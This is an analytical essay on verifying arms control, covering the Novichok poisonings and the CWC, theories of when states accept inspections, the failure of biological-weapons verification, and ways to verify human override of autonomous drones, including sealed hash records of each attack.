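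The agent belonged to a family called Novichok, which Soviet chemists began developing in the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked at the institute responsible, revealed the programme in the early 1990s, before the CWC opened for signature. The negotiators still left these chemicals off the schedules, so inspectors had no reason to look for them at chemical plants, and Russia never declared any.

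The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and found it to be very pure, but did not establish who had made it. The British case against Russia rested mainly on police and intelligence evidence about two men who had flown in from Moscow for the weekend and whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers. The men told Russian television that they had come to see Salisbury cathedral. The Russian government denied any part in the attack and the existence of any programme called Novichok, and suggested that several Western countries, including Britain, could have made the chemical.

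In November 2019 the treaty's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1. Russia had submitted one of the two proposals they adopted. The new entries soon proved too narrow. On 20 August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia to Moscow, and a German military laboratory found a Novichok agent in his blood. Laboratories chosen by the OPCW confirmed that the agent resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list. Using it was still illegal under the general purpose criterion.

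Russian officials said they had seen no evidence of a crime. Doctors in the Siberian city of Omsk, who treated Navalny first, had reported finding no poison and diagnosed a metabolic problem. In October 2021 a group of 45 countries used the treaty's consultation procedure to question Russia about the case, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

Navalny died in an Arctic prison colony in February 2024, and Russian authorities attributed his death to natural causes. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, the frog poison not listed in the schedules. This finding came from the five governments' own investigations, so it has less independent support than the 2020 result. Russia sent the OPCW a series of diplomatic notes in the three weeks after the announcement. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions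 on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Salisbury attack and Navalny's death, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

In 2017, inspectors certified only that Russia had destroyed the stockpile it had declared, so none of this shows that they made a mistake. The Salisbury attackers needed no more nerve agent than would fit in a perfume bottle. A small laboratory can make and store that much, and it would not be militarily significant by Nitze's standard. Negotiators designed the inspections to prevent chemical warfare. A system that could also find an assassin's supply would need access to every laboratory in the country.

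### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

Challenge inspections are the treaty's main tool for investigating undeclared sites, and under its rules they are easy to start. One member's request is enough unless three quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The council has 41 members, so the suspected state would need 31 votes to block an inspection. No member has requested one in almost 30 years, despite the suspicions about Syria and Russia.

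Governments had an alternative in Syria's case, because a September 2013 decision by the OPCW's council already allowed inspectors to visit any site that a member named, unless the director-general considered the visit unwarranted. But it was hard to know which site to name and to get there safely during a war.

Governments rarely explain why they have not requested an inspection, so the reasons in Russia's case are partly guesswork. The most convincing is that the search would probably have failed. Wasil mentions that a state receives 12 hours' notice, but this is only the minimum warning before inspectors land. The state then has up to 36 hours to bring them to the edge of the site, and can argue about where the boundary lies. It does not have to let them inside until 108 hours after they land. Including the notice, staff could have five days to prepare. In that time they could easily remove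 a few flasks and clean a laboratory, though they could not hide a factory.

A failed inspection would have left Britain worse off than no inspection. Russia denied everything and could have presented a clean report from an international body as proof of innocence. Britain might also have revealed what its intelligence services knew, and who had told them, by requesting the right site. Russia could have retaliated by demanding to inspect Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, which Russian officials had suggested as a possible source of the agent. Britain could probably have hosted such a visit safely under managed access, but the visit would have helped Russia portray the affair as a dispute between two equally suspect countries.

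Britain also had quicker ways to respond. It invited the OPCW to test the samples from Salisbury, which did not require Russia's consent, and more than 20 countries joined it in expelling Russian diplomats. Ukraine has likewise asked the OPCW for technical help over tear gas and has not requested a challenge inspection in Russia.

The problem has probably become worse because no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. If members had requested them over minor doubts in the 1990s, a request might now seem fairly ordinary. Instead, the first one will look like a grave accusation, and a government will want to be almost certain of success before making it. The threat of an inspection did not make Syria declare everything. It may still have discouraged some states from building large secret factories, but nobody can measure that.

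### How much the inspections achieved

The OPCW was right to doubt Syria's declaration. From 2014 it told its members that the declaration had gaps, and it never certified it as complete. But it did not find the hidden munitions until May 2026, and Syrian forces used sarin in the meantime. By Nitze's standard of timely detection, the delay was a failure. Better inspections would have corrected only part of it, because the governments that could have acted on the early warnings disagreed about whether to act.

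The OPCW's certificates of destruction deserve a high level of trust, but a state's claim to have no other chemical weapons remains much less certain, even after years of inspections. Similarly, if a developer deleted an AI model in front of inspectors, its claim to have kept no copy would be much less certain than the deletion.

A permanent organisation still made a large difference. After the Sverdlovsk outbreak, outside scientists waited 13 years to investigate on site. The OPCW had spent a decade collecting samples and testimony about Syria and listing unanswered questions, and it had inspectors ready when the government changed. They found the hidden munitions within 18 months.

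However, the inspectors got this access because rebels had overthrown Assad. No treaty procedure had given them as much while he was in power. Russia's government has not changed, and the OPCW has had no comparable chance to search the country's archives or interview its weapons scientists.

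## Why chemical weapons got inspections and biological weapons did not

Chemical inspectors missed a great deal in Syria, but the BWC has never had an inspectorate. Political scientists have a general theory of when states accept inspections. It explains many arms agreements well, but it does not easily explain the difference between the chemical and biological treaties.

### What inspectors see besides weapons

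Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often gain by agreeing to stop, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this by the risk that inspections pose to the inspected state. Inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see things that would help their own government in a war, such as the weak points of a military base. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can show that it is not arming by allowing inspections.

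An agreement therefore needs monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement) but does not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement (the security requirement).

Coe and Vaynman express this in a model with one state that might arm and another that monitors it. In each period, a secret weapons programme has a probability *p* of succeeding. If it does not succeed, the monitoring state still detects the attempt with probability *q*. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the agreement deters cheating if:

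(*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)) × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

Here *S* is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or a war. The monitoring state can use this value to reward compliance. *G* is what the cheat gains from a successful programme, and *k* is the programme's cost. The left side is the chance that the cheating is discovered, multiplied by the reward the cheat would then lose. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

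Suppose the programme has a 10% chance of success, costs 1 unit and would be worth 50, while the agreement is worth 10. The expected profit from cheating is 4, so to deter cheating, the chance of exposure has to be at least 40%, and monitors have to catch at least one failed attempt in three. An agreement is possible if the inspected state can safely allow inspections that catch half of failed attempts, but not if inspections that catch more than one in five would leave it open to attack.

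In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was arming, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could keep allowing more access until the other side was satisfied.

How badly the two requirements conflict depends partly on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the nuclear material for bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Production takes place in a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Bomb-making is a small activity that a state could hide at any military base, so inspectors would have to see many more secrets to be equally confident that it was complying. The conflict is also less severe in a country with a free press and privately owned factories, which has less to lose from inspectors than a closed country whose army owns the factories.

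Coe and Vaynman's historical cases mostly fit their argument. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. France wanted inspections of land and air forces, but Britain refused because they would have revealed its weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman also argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it feared that the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. This explanation fits the years after 1996, when Iraq had suspended its programmes, better than the early 1990s, when it was hiding biological weapons.

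### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extend the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They start with distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell the military use of a technology from its civilian use. It has four attributes:

- physical characteristics: a battleship looks different from a cargo ship, but a germ looks the same in a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory
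- development pathways: the military and civilian versions may need different equipment and production methods, or the same ones
- deployment patterns: armies may keep the technology in distinctive places, such as missile silos
- conversion speed: the faster a state can turn the civilian version into a weapon, the less time others have to notice.

When distinguishability is low, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect a violation. Whether they can tolerate such inspections depends on integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated. An inspector checking a civilian drone factory for armed drones might learn how a country builds its other military drones, or how a company makes its batteries. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear power station learns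 little about the country's tanks.

Combining the two dimensions gives four zones:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Permissive zone: few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Disclosure constraint: states agree, but rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. Example: warships |
| **Low distinguishability** | Detection constraint: states need intrusive inspections and can often tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology | Dead zone: states need intrusive inspections but cannot tolerate them. Example: cyber weapons |

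Vaynman and Volpe tested this theory on 24 weapons technologies, from firearms to lasers. They split technologies whose attributes changed into separate periods, which gave 29 episodes. By their own assessment, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one moderately supports it and five are neutral.

The most persuasive examples are technologies that moved from one zone to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the military, so American officials wanted to inspect both programmes, but the Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s, the military was putting its missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. American officials stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in the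 SALT talks.

The purpose of space technology, by contrast, became harder to identify. Early satellites had obvious purposes, and the 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of orbit has no verification provisions. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck one. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about American space systems.

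Even the missile case has another explanation, because spy satellites improved greatly between 1964 and the SALT talks. Coe and Vaynman use the same two negotiations to show what better intelligence can do. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American analysts attributed their new confidence to differences between the rockets, not to better satellites, but both probably helped.

Some of the other episodes are weaker evidence than their ratings suggest. Motor vehicles are rated as strong support because no agreement limits them, but the table includes no evidence that governments ever considered one. In the detection zone, the nuclear inspections that states accepted and the missile freeze they rejected are both rated as strong support, so it is hard to see what result there would have counted against the theory.

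### Identical codes, different outcomes

Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same codes. Both have low distinguishability. Their military integration is also low, because armies kept these weapons in a few specialised units, and their civilian integration is high, because much of the economy depends on the two industries. Yet chemicals appear in the detection zone, with an intrusive inspection system, and biotechnology since 1953 appears in the dead zone, with a treaty that lacks one.

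None of the four zones covers a technology that is niche in one realm and widespread in the other. In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe say that its zone depends on whether military or commercial concerns played the bigger role in the negotiations. Military officials saw benefits in chemical inspections and few risks. Chemical companies wanted to protect their secrets, but their technology was mature and competitors had little to learn from a visit. The industry was also used to government inspectors. Biotechnology companies were closely guarding new discoveries and actively opposed inspections.

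This history is plausible, but it explains the difference only after the fact. To place a mixed technology in a zone, a researcher has to study the negotiations whose outcome the theory is supposed to predict. Fixing a rule in advance would not make the theory predict the difference. The article assumes that governments care most about military secrets and almost as much about economic ones. If military integration alone decided the zone, biotechnology would join chemicals in the detection zone, where inspections should have been possible. If high integration in either the military or the economy were enough, chemicals would join biotechnology in the dead zone, and the CWC would be a clear counterexample.

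The table's placements mostly fit the rule that counts high integration in either realm. Of the 29 episodes, 11 have mixed codes, and all of these except chemicals are in the high-integration zones. Eight of those ten are widespread in armed forces, so they belong there under both rules. The other two, biotechnology and airships, have the same mix as chemicals but are in the high-integration zones.

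The dates also fit the theory poorly. Vaynman and Volpe count biotechnology as highly integrated from 1953, when scientists worked out the structure of DNA. But by their own account, commercial uses took off only after 1973, when a practical method of genetic engineering appeared, and American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982. American and Soviet negotiators had already dropped inspections from the BWC in 1971. Commercial secrecy can therefore hardly explain the original omission, though it might explain the failure in 2001. Vaynman and Volpe explain the omission by a factor outside their theory. American officials thought biological weapons had little military value, so they did not expect the Soviet Union to gain much by cheating.

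A different coding might work better. Vaynman and Volpe treat the growing military use of biotechnology, including in medicine and materials, as part of its civilian integration. They also acknowledge that an enemy could exploit access to defensive research. If they counted this work as military, biotechnology would score higher than chemical weapons on military integration, and the theory would distinguish the two cases without referring to the negotiations. But the same rule would have to apply to chemical defence and to the many ordinary chemicals that armies use.

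### Did commercial secrecy decide it?

In a July 1998 position paper, the main American drug industry association, PhRMA, warned that providing data and allowing inspections could expose companies' secrets, harm their reputations and raise the price of medicines, according to BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*. But PhRMA objected mainly to routine visits, and supported investigations of suspected violations and annual declarations.

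The same association had backed inspections under the CWC. FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* lists PhRMA, with more than 100 member companies, and the Biotechnology Industry Organization, with more than 650 members and affiliates, among the groups that urged the US Senate to approve the treaty. Drug companies were willing to let international inspectors into some of their plants. But CWC inspectors look for a limited set of chemicals, while biological inspectors would have examined the strains and fermentation methods that many of these companies depend on.

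Other specialists thought that companies could protect these secrets. Sullivan and Gorka (2000), in *The bioweapons convention's impact on bioindustry*, expected the chemical treaty's managed access rules to offer a solution for drug companies too. The American think tank CSIS later brought together drug and biotechnology industry experts to work out how inspectors could monitor their sites without exposing trade secrets.

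Drug companies may also have had less influence on the outcome than Vaynman and Volpe suppose. *The Relationship Between Scientists, Industry and US Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (2007), an unpublished conference paper, concludes that the companies played a minor role in the American rejection of the protocol, although people often blame them for it. Their demands did help weaken the proposed visits, which made it easier for officials to dismiss the protocol as ineffective. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress*, American officials mainly objected in public that the draft was not robust enough and that it put commercial secrets at risk. More robust inspections would have put those secrets at greater risk, which is the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe.

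### The rival explanations

Political timing does not fully explain why only chemical weapons got inspections. Negotiators completed the CWC in 1992, soon after the Cold War ended and the Gulf War heightened fears of chemical attack. The biological protocol reached its final stage in 2001, under an American administration that the Arms Control Association accused of antipathy to arms treaties. The change of government explains why the biological talks ended so abruptly. But President George H. W. Bush's administration had already blocked negotiations on biological verification in September 1991, while it was helping to finish a chemical treaty that included inspections.

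Ward blames the 1994 negotiating mandate, which let Russia and the developing countries hold out for their own demands. But the mandate cannot explain the American refusal in 1991, which came three years earlier, and the chemical talks survived late demands for concessions.

The order of events may have mattered more than the mandate. Western governments would not agree to ban chemical weapons without inspections, so a state that wanted the ban had to accept them. The ban on biological weapons had already been in force for almost 20 years when negotiators began to discuss inspections seriously, so a government could reject the protocol without losing the ban.

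NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) attributes the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of a verification system to the difficulty of proving that someone means to do harm. That difficulty is real, but the Chemical Weapons Convention also defines weapons by purpose, and its members still agreed on inspections. They did so partly by attaching quantities to the definition. It is unclear whether quantities would be as informative for germs.

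Several countries had large stocks of chemical weapons in the 1980s, and each wanted proof that the others were destroying theirs. Checking the destruction also gave inspectors a definite task that they could do well. In 2001, no country acknowledged having a biological stockpile to destroy. This difference explains why the CWC has inspectors at destruction plants, but not why governments also let them into thousands of civilian factories with no connection to the stockpiles.

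**An older and more regulated industry.** Chemical companies had spent decades under environmental and safety rules, and many of their processes were old. The American industry had lobbied against an earlier chemical weapons treaty in the 1960s, but lawsuits over the herbicide Agent Orange and disasters such as the gas leak at Bhopal in India gave it a reputation to repair. By 1990, American firms were refusing to sell the army an ingredient for new nerve gas weapons. Supporting the treaty could improve a chemical company's image, whereas drug companies feared that a visit by weapons inspectors would damage theirs.

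The chemical industry also provided expertise. The Indian defence institute IDSA (2012) describes a 1991 study of how inspectors could track thiodiglycol, a mustard gas ingredient. The study settled many technical questions about inspecting industry. Familiarity with regulation is a weaker part of the explanation, because drug factories were at least as used to government inspectors as chemical plants were. The industries' differences in maturity and reputation seem to have mattered more.

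An army needs tonnes of chemical agent to affect a battle, so inspections can be useful even if they miss a few kilograms. Ward writes that a few kilograms of a biological agent, spread effectively, could sicken or kill many thousands of people, and that the equipment to make it might fit in a single room. Inspectors would therefore have to search many more places to be equally confident. However, the states known to have prepared for biological warfare worked on a much larger scale. The Soviet Union built plants that could make hundreds of tons of anthrax, and Iraq filled bombs and warheads with biological agents, so inspections that could find only large programmes might still have been worth having.

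Chemical inspectors can check whether the amounts a plant bought, used, sold and stored add up. This check is less useful for bacteria, because a missing vial may grow into a drum's worth within a week. Ward argues that a state no longer needs a stockpile, since it could take over a legitimate factory and grow a large quantity from starter cultures within days. Modern plants can also remove the traces within hours. But chemical plants can switch products fairly quickly too, and the growth medium in Iraq showed that a biological programme can leave a paper trail even after the bacteria are gone. The speed of growth and clean-up also doesn't explain the 1971 decision, because American officials then regarded biological weapons as the easier problem.

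Inspecting a biodefence laboratory that studies how to protect soldiers from anthrax may reveal which germs they are not protected against. In 2001 the US Defense Department and the CIA had secret biodefence research that visits might have exposed, so they had a reason to oppose the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention whatever its effect on industry. Governments accept inspections of their chemical defence work, but that work is confined to small quantities at a few sites and is easier to describe without revealing a weakness. Other countries with biodefence programmes were willing to accept the protocol. Secrecy may have mattered more to the United States because its programme was the largest.

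| Explanation | What it explains | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrecy | The drug industry's opposition to routine visits | The industry supported CWC inspections and may have had little influence in 2001; most commercial biotechnology came after 1971 |
| Politics of 1992 and 2001 | The sudden American withdrawal | The government that helped finish the CWC also blocked biological talks in 1991 |
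| Negotiating mandate | Years of deadlock over definitions and trade | The United States had refused before the mandate existed |
| Difficulty of proving intent | Why a suspicious biological site is hard to judge | The CWC also defines weapons by purpose |
| Existing stockpiles | Inspectors at chemical destruction plants | It does not explain inspections of civilian factories |
| Older, regulated industry | Chemical companies' help with the CWC | Drug companies were also heavily regulated |
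| Small quantities | Why biological inspections need much more access | Known state programmes were large |
| Growth and fast clean-up | Why accounting and occasional visits work poorly | Iraq's purchases gave it away; officials thought biological weapons the easier problem in 1971 |
| Biodefence secrecy | Resistance within the American government | Other states with biodefence programmes accepted the protocol |

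Negotiators left inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1971 because the Soviet Union refused them and the United States thought biological weapons too unimportant to insist. An attempt to add inspections failed in 2001 for a different reason. By 1991 American officials took the weapons more seriously but doubted that inspections could find them.

The small quantities a biological weapon requires and the speed at which germs grow best explain that doubt, because they are real differences between germs and chemicals. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspectors needed more access to biological sites than to chemical ones for the same chance of detection, while drug companies and biodefence laboratories could safely allow less. Vaynman and Volpe's theory can describe this situation, but their codes cannot show it, because they assign the same "low" distinguishability to a plant that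 makes tonnes of nerve agent and a room that makes a few kilograms of anthrax.

The technology did not make the failure to agree on biological inspections inevitable, however. The Clinton administration also doubted that inspections could reliably detect violations but thought imperfect checks were worth having, while the George W. Bush administration thought the same kind of checks would be worse than none.

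### The prediction for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They argue that a military AI system will probably look like a civilian one, with any signs of its purpose buried in its code. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need access to the system's inner workings. But armed forces and companies will use AI for so many things that even limited access could reveal secrets about other weapons or products. Vaynman and Volpe call the resulting obstacles to controlling AI insurmountable, and expect them to remain even when governments understand the technology better.

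The problems with how chemical and biological weapons were coded weaken this prediction less than they might seem to, because AI, unlike chemical weapons, is not a niche military technology. If AI is highly integrated in both military and civilian use, it falls in the same category as cyber weapons, modern drones and anti-satellite weapons. None of these had an arms control agreement in the period Vaynman and Volpe studied, which ended in 2020.

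A more serious objection is that their test did not cover technologies like AI. They left out enabling technologies such as computers and semiconductors, which only improve weapons, because governments have little reason to limit them and including them would have made the theory look better than it is. Yet they describe AI as an enabling technology. The theory may not fit AI as well as it fits complete weapons.

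How easily an agreement can be verified may also depend on what it limits. Coe and Vaynman found a ban on producing nuclear material easier to check than a ban on making bombs from it. AI includes both translation apps and missile targeting software, and a limit on one narrow part could require much less access than a limit on all of it. Some researchers propose technical checks that would confirm one fact about an AI system without exposing the rest, much as the OPCW's restricted software limits what inspectors see when they analyse a chemical sample.

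For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend that states make rules about actions whose effects others can observe, instead of limiting what anyone develops or owns. The 1925 Geneva Protocol did this by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war while leaving states free to make them. Enforcing such a rule does not require laboratory inspections, but other states can respond only after the damage is done, and they have to establish who did it. Investigators took more than nine years to do so for one chlorine attack in Syria.

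Vaynman and Volpe use "behaviours" to mean the conduct of states, such as attacking a satellite or using poison gas, whereas the behaviour of an AI model is how the software responds to its inputs. A rule that a model must be unable to help someone make a pathogen limits what the software can do. That is a limit on a capability in their sense, so their advice does not remove the need to examine that capability. A rule that a person must be able to stop an autonomous weapon is closer to a limit on state conduct, since armies decide how to use their weapons. But an observer who sees a missile hit its target cannot tell whether anyone could have stopped it.

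## Verifying that a human can override an autonomous weapon

A person can override an autonomous weapon only if they have a control that stops or redirects it, a communications link to transmit the command, enough time and information to decide, and permission to use the control. The weapon's software must also execute the command.

### The parts of an override

Some of these parts are physical objects that an inspector could examine. Others are settings, orders or code, which the owner can change without touching the hardware.

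| Part | Physical elements | Settings, rules and code | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or abort control | Button, wiring, console | What the command makes the weapon do | Give the command during a flight |
| Communications link | Radios, antennas, cables, satellites | Encryption, and what the weapon does if it loses the link | Measure the delay, then cut the link and watch |
| Time and information | Sensor range, weapon speed, screen | When the software alerts the operator, what it shows, how many weapons one person supervises | Time a trained operator in a realistic exercise |
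| Authority | Keys or cards that unlock the console | Orders, training, rules on who may call off an attack | Read the orders and interview operators separately |
| Software that obeys | The computer it runs on | All of it | Test the weapon's behaviour, or read the code if the host allows |

The time an operator has to abort an attack depends heavily on the weapon's software. Suppose a drone flies at 40 metres a second and its camera can recognise a vehicle from 800 metres away. The drone needs 20 seconds to reach the vehicle. If the software alerts the operator immediately, and the picture and the abort command each take a second to travel, the operator has about 18 seconds to decide. If the owner sets the software to alert the operator only at 200 metres, the operator has about three seconds with the same button, radio and drone.

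A person with plenty of time to override a weapon may still have the wrong information. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, where the Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that identified the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform, as a probable cause. The system had processed old data that still listed the school as a military compound, so even an officer with a reliable abort button would have had no reason to press it.

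The least technical thing to verify is whether the operator has the authority to override the weapon. If orders forbid calling off an attack without a superior's consent, the operator may not reach the superior in time. Operators also tend to trust a machine that is usually right, a habit known as automation bias. An inspector can read the orders but would find it much harder to learn what happens to an operator who keeps overruling the software.

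### One drone with two modes

A small armed drone that searches a road for military vehicles could have two modes. In approval mode, its software picks out a likely target, sends the picture to an operator and waits. The drone attacks if the operator approves and flies home if nobody answers. In autonomous mode, it still picks out the target and sends the picture, but it attacks without waiting for an answer. An operator may still be able to call off the attack, but only while the communication link works.

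A rule that a person must approve every attack would forbid autonomous mode. A looser rule, that a person must be able to override the weapon, would allow autonomous mode as long as the link worked and the operator had time to intervene.

An inspector examining the drone on the ground would see the same airframe, explosive, camera, computer and radio in both modes. The console might show a request for approval in one mode and only a map in the other, but the owner can change the display too. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote that converting such a weapon to full autonomy could be as simple as flipping a switch in the software. Both are physicists who work on arms control, and they wrote the paper for a group of scientists that campaigns for limits on military robots.

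Nuclear inspectors once had a similar problem telling apart two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked alike from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished them by measuring neutrons, which differed because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. The drone's two modes have no such physical difference to measure.

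The inspector could ask for a demonstration. The host flies the drone towards a dummy vehicle, and the operator withholds approval, then gives it, then aborts at the last moment. The most useful test would be to cut the link, because an army has most to gain from autonomy when the signal is lost. If the drone turns back each time, the inspector has learned that this drone, running that day's software, obeyed under those conditions.

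Choosing the drone at random from a warehouse would make it harder for the host to prepare a special one, but would not rule out a second mode that the host left switched off. The software could also recognise a test range from its coordinates and behave differently there. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

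Reading the code would answer some of these questions, but Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject that as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed it and the inspectors found nothing wrong, the owner could soon afterwards load a version that lets the drone attack on its own. Altmann therefore considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously.

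Designers could move part of the override from code into hardware. A separate circuit could keep the explosive unarmed until it received a coded signal from the operator, much as coded locks guard American nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. An inspector could examine the circuit without reading the drone's main program. The owner could still program the operator's console to send the code automatically, or bypass the circuit after the inspection. But rewiring a thousand drones takes longer than sending them a software update and leaves more evidence for the next inspector to find.

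A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible. But such a ban is not achievable, because around 40 countries already had armed drones in 2024, by Altmann's count.

In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann pointed to testing as another source of evidence, arguing that an effective autonomous weapon would need extensive trials in autonomous mode, which a state would find hard to hide. This argument is weaker for the two-mode drone because its target recognition also runs in approval mode. The owner can learn from every lawful mission how often the operator agreed with the software. A state could therefore collect most of the performance data it needed without switching on autonomous mode.

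### What governments have promised

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and the directive also requires realistic testing. All these checks are internal, and no other government has a right to see the results.

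The 2012 version separated semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones by whether a human operator "selects" the target, but Gubrud and Altmann found it vague because it did not explain what selecting involves. An operator might have to mark one vehicle among several on a screen, or might only have to say "go" when the software offers a single choice.

International talks on lethal autonomous weapons have taken place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) wrote elements of a possible agreement. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), covered several parts of a human override. Under this draft, states should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, limit where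 and how long they operate, and prevent them from significantly changing their own mission without human intervention.

The draft also asked states to ensure that someone could deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that the weapon could destroy or deactivate itself. A weapon that shuts itself down after an hour might therefore satisfy the rule even if nobody could stop it during that hour.

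The draft relied on each state to check its own compliance and provided for no inspections or international body. States would test their weapons, review whether they were lawful, and review them again after modifications that significantly affected targeting. They would also need internal procedures for investigating incidents, and could voluntarily exchange information about their legal reviews.

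The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after several late cuts. A July draft had required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked governments to keep those requirements, but they were removed, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Traceability would have mattered most for verification, because it could have required armed forces to keep records that an outsider might one day check.

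The chair also removed the December version's paragraph against making or stockpiling autonomous weapons that states could not use lawfully. Some delegations objected to the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Without a rule on making or owning the weapons, an inspector would have little to check before an attack.

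The final report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of" finding, choosing and lethally attacking a target without intervention by its operator. In the closing session, the chair said that the wording was meant literally. According to a United Nations transcript, the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on the system's purpose or main function. The biological and chemical treaties, by contrast, define weapons largely by purpose.

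Under a test based on capability, inspectors don't have to determine intent, and the test seems to cover the two-mode drone even when its owner uses only approval mode. It is less clear whether it covers a drone that would need a software update to attack on its own. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a network may link one sensor, one computer and one launcher for a particular attack and different ones for the next. An inspector could therefore test every unit separately without seeing the "combination" that the definition describes as a weapon.

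Governments also disagree about what the report commits them to. Türkiye said for the record that the report does not require constant direct human control or the sharing of source code. Russia accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide its form, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If each state chooses its own form of control, inspectors have no common standard to test against.

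The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning on the last night, the draft called only for negotiating "an instrument", and Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving open its legal status and content, including anything on verification.

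Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. Wan and colleagues recommend copying the talks that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions, where states set a deadline and allowed voting. The United States, Russia and China are not among that treaty's 111 signatories. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also lack them at first, but its members could test verification methods on one another.

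The only joint statement by the United States and China on human control came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define human control, arrange to exchange information or provide a way to check compliance. Inspections would be very hard to arrange, since an inspector who learned how a state orders a nuclear launch might also learn how to prevent one. The statement also covers only the decision itself. A president who had ten minutes to act on an AI-generated warning would still be making the decision, but with the same limits on time and information as the drone operator.

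### Sealed records of each attack

Since inspections beforehand can establish so little, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking afterwards. Their treaty would require a person to choose each target and order each attack, with narrow exceptions for defences against incoming missiles and shells. The armed forces would keep a sealed record of every attack by a remotely operated weapon. The system would work like this:

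1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also records who the operator and the responsible commander were, which it could read from physical keys that each of them carries.
2. Software turns the record into a short code called a hash. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record.
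3. A "glass box" on the console stores the hash with the time of the command. The name refers to its open design, which every member of the treaty may examine.
4. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fired.
5. An international organisation regularly collects the hashes and times. The state keeps the records themselves.
6. Months later, the organisation asks for the records of particular attacks. It computes each hash again and compares it with the one it already holds.

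If the hashes match, the state has not altered the record since sealing it. The recorded times also matter, because a command that caused an attack must have come before it. If a weapon fired with no earlier command in its glass box, the state would need to explain why.

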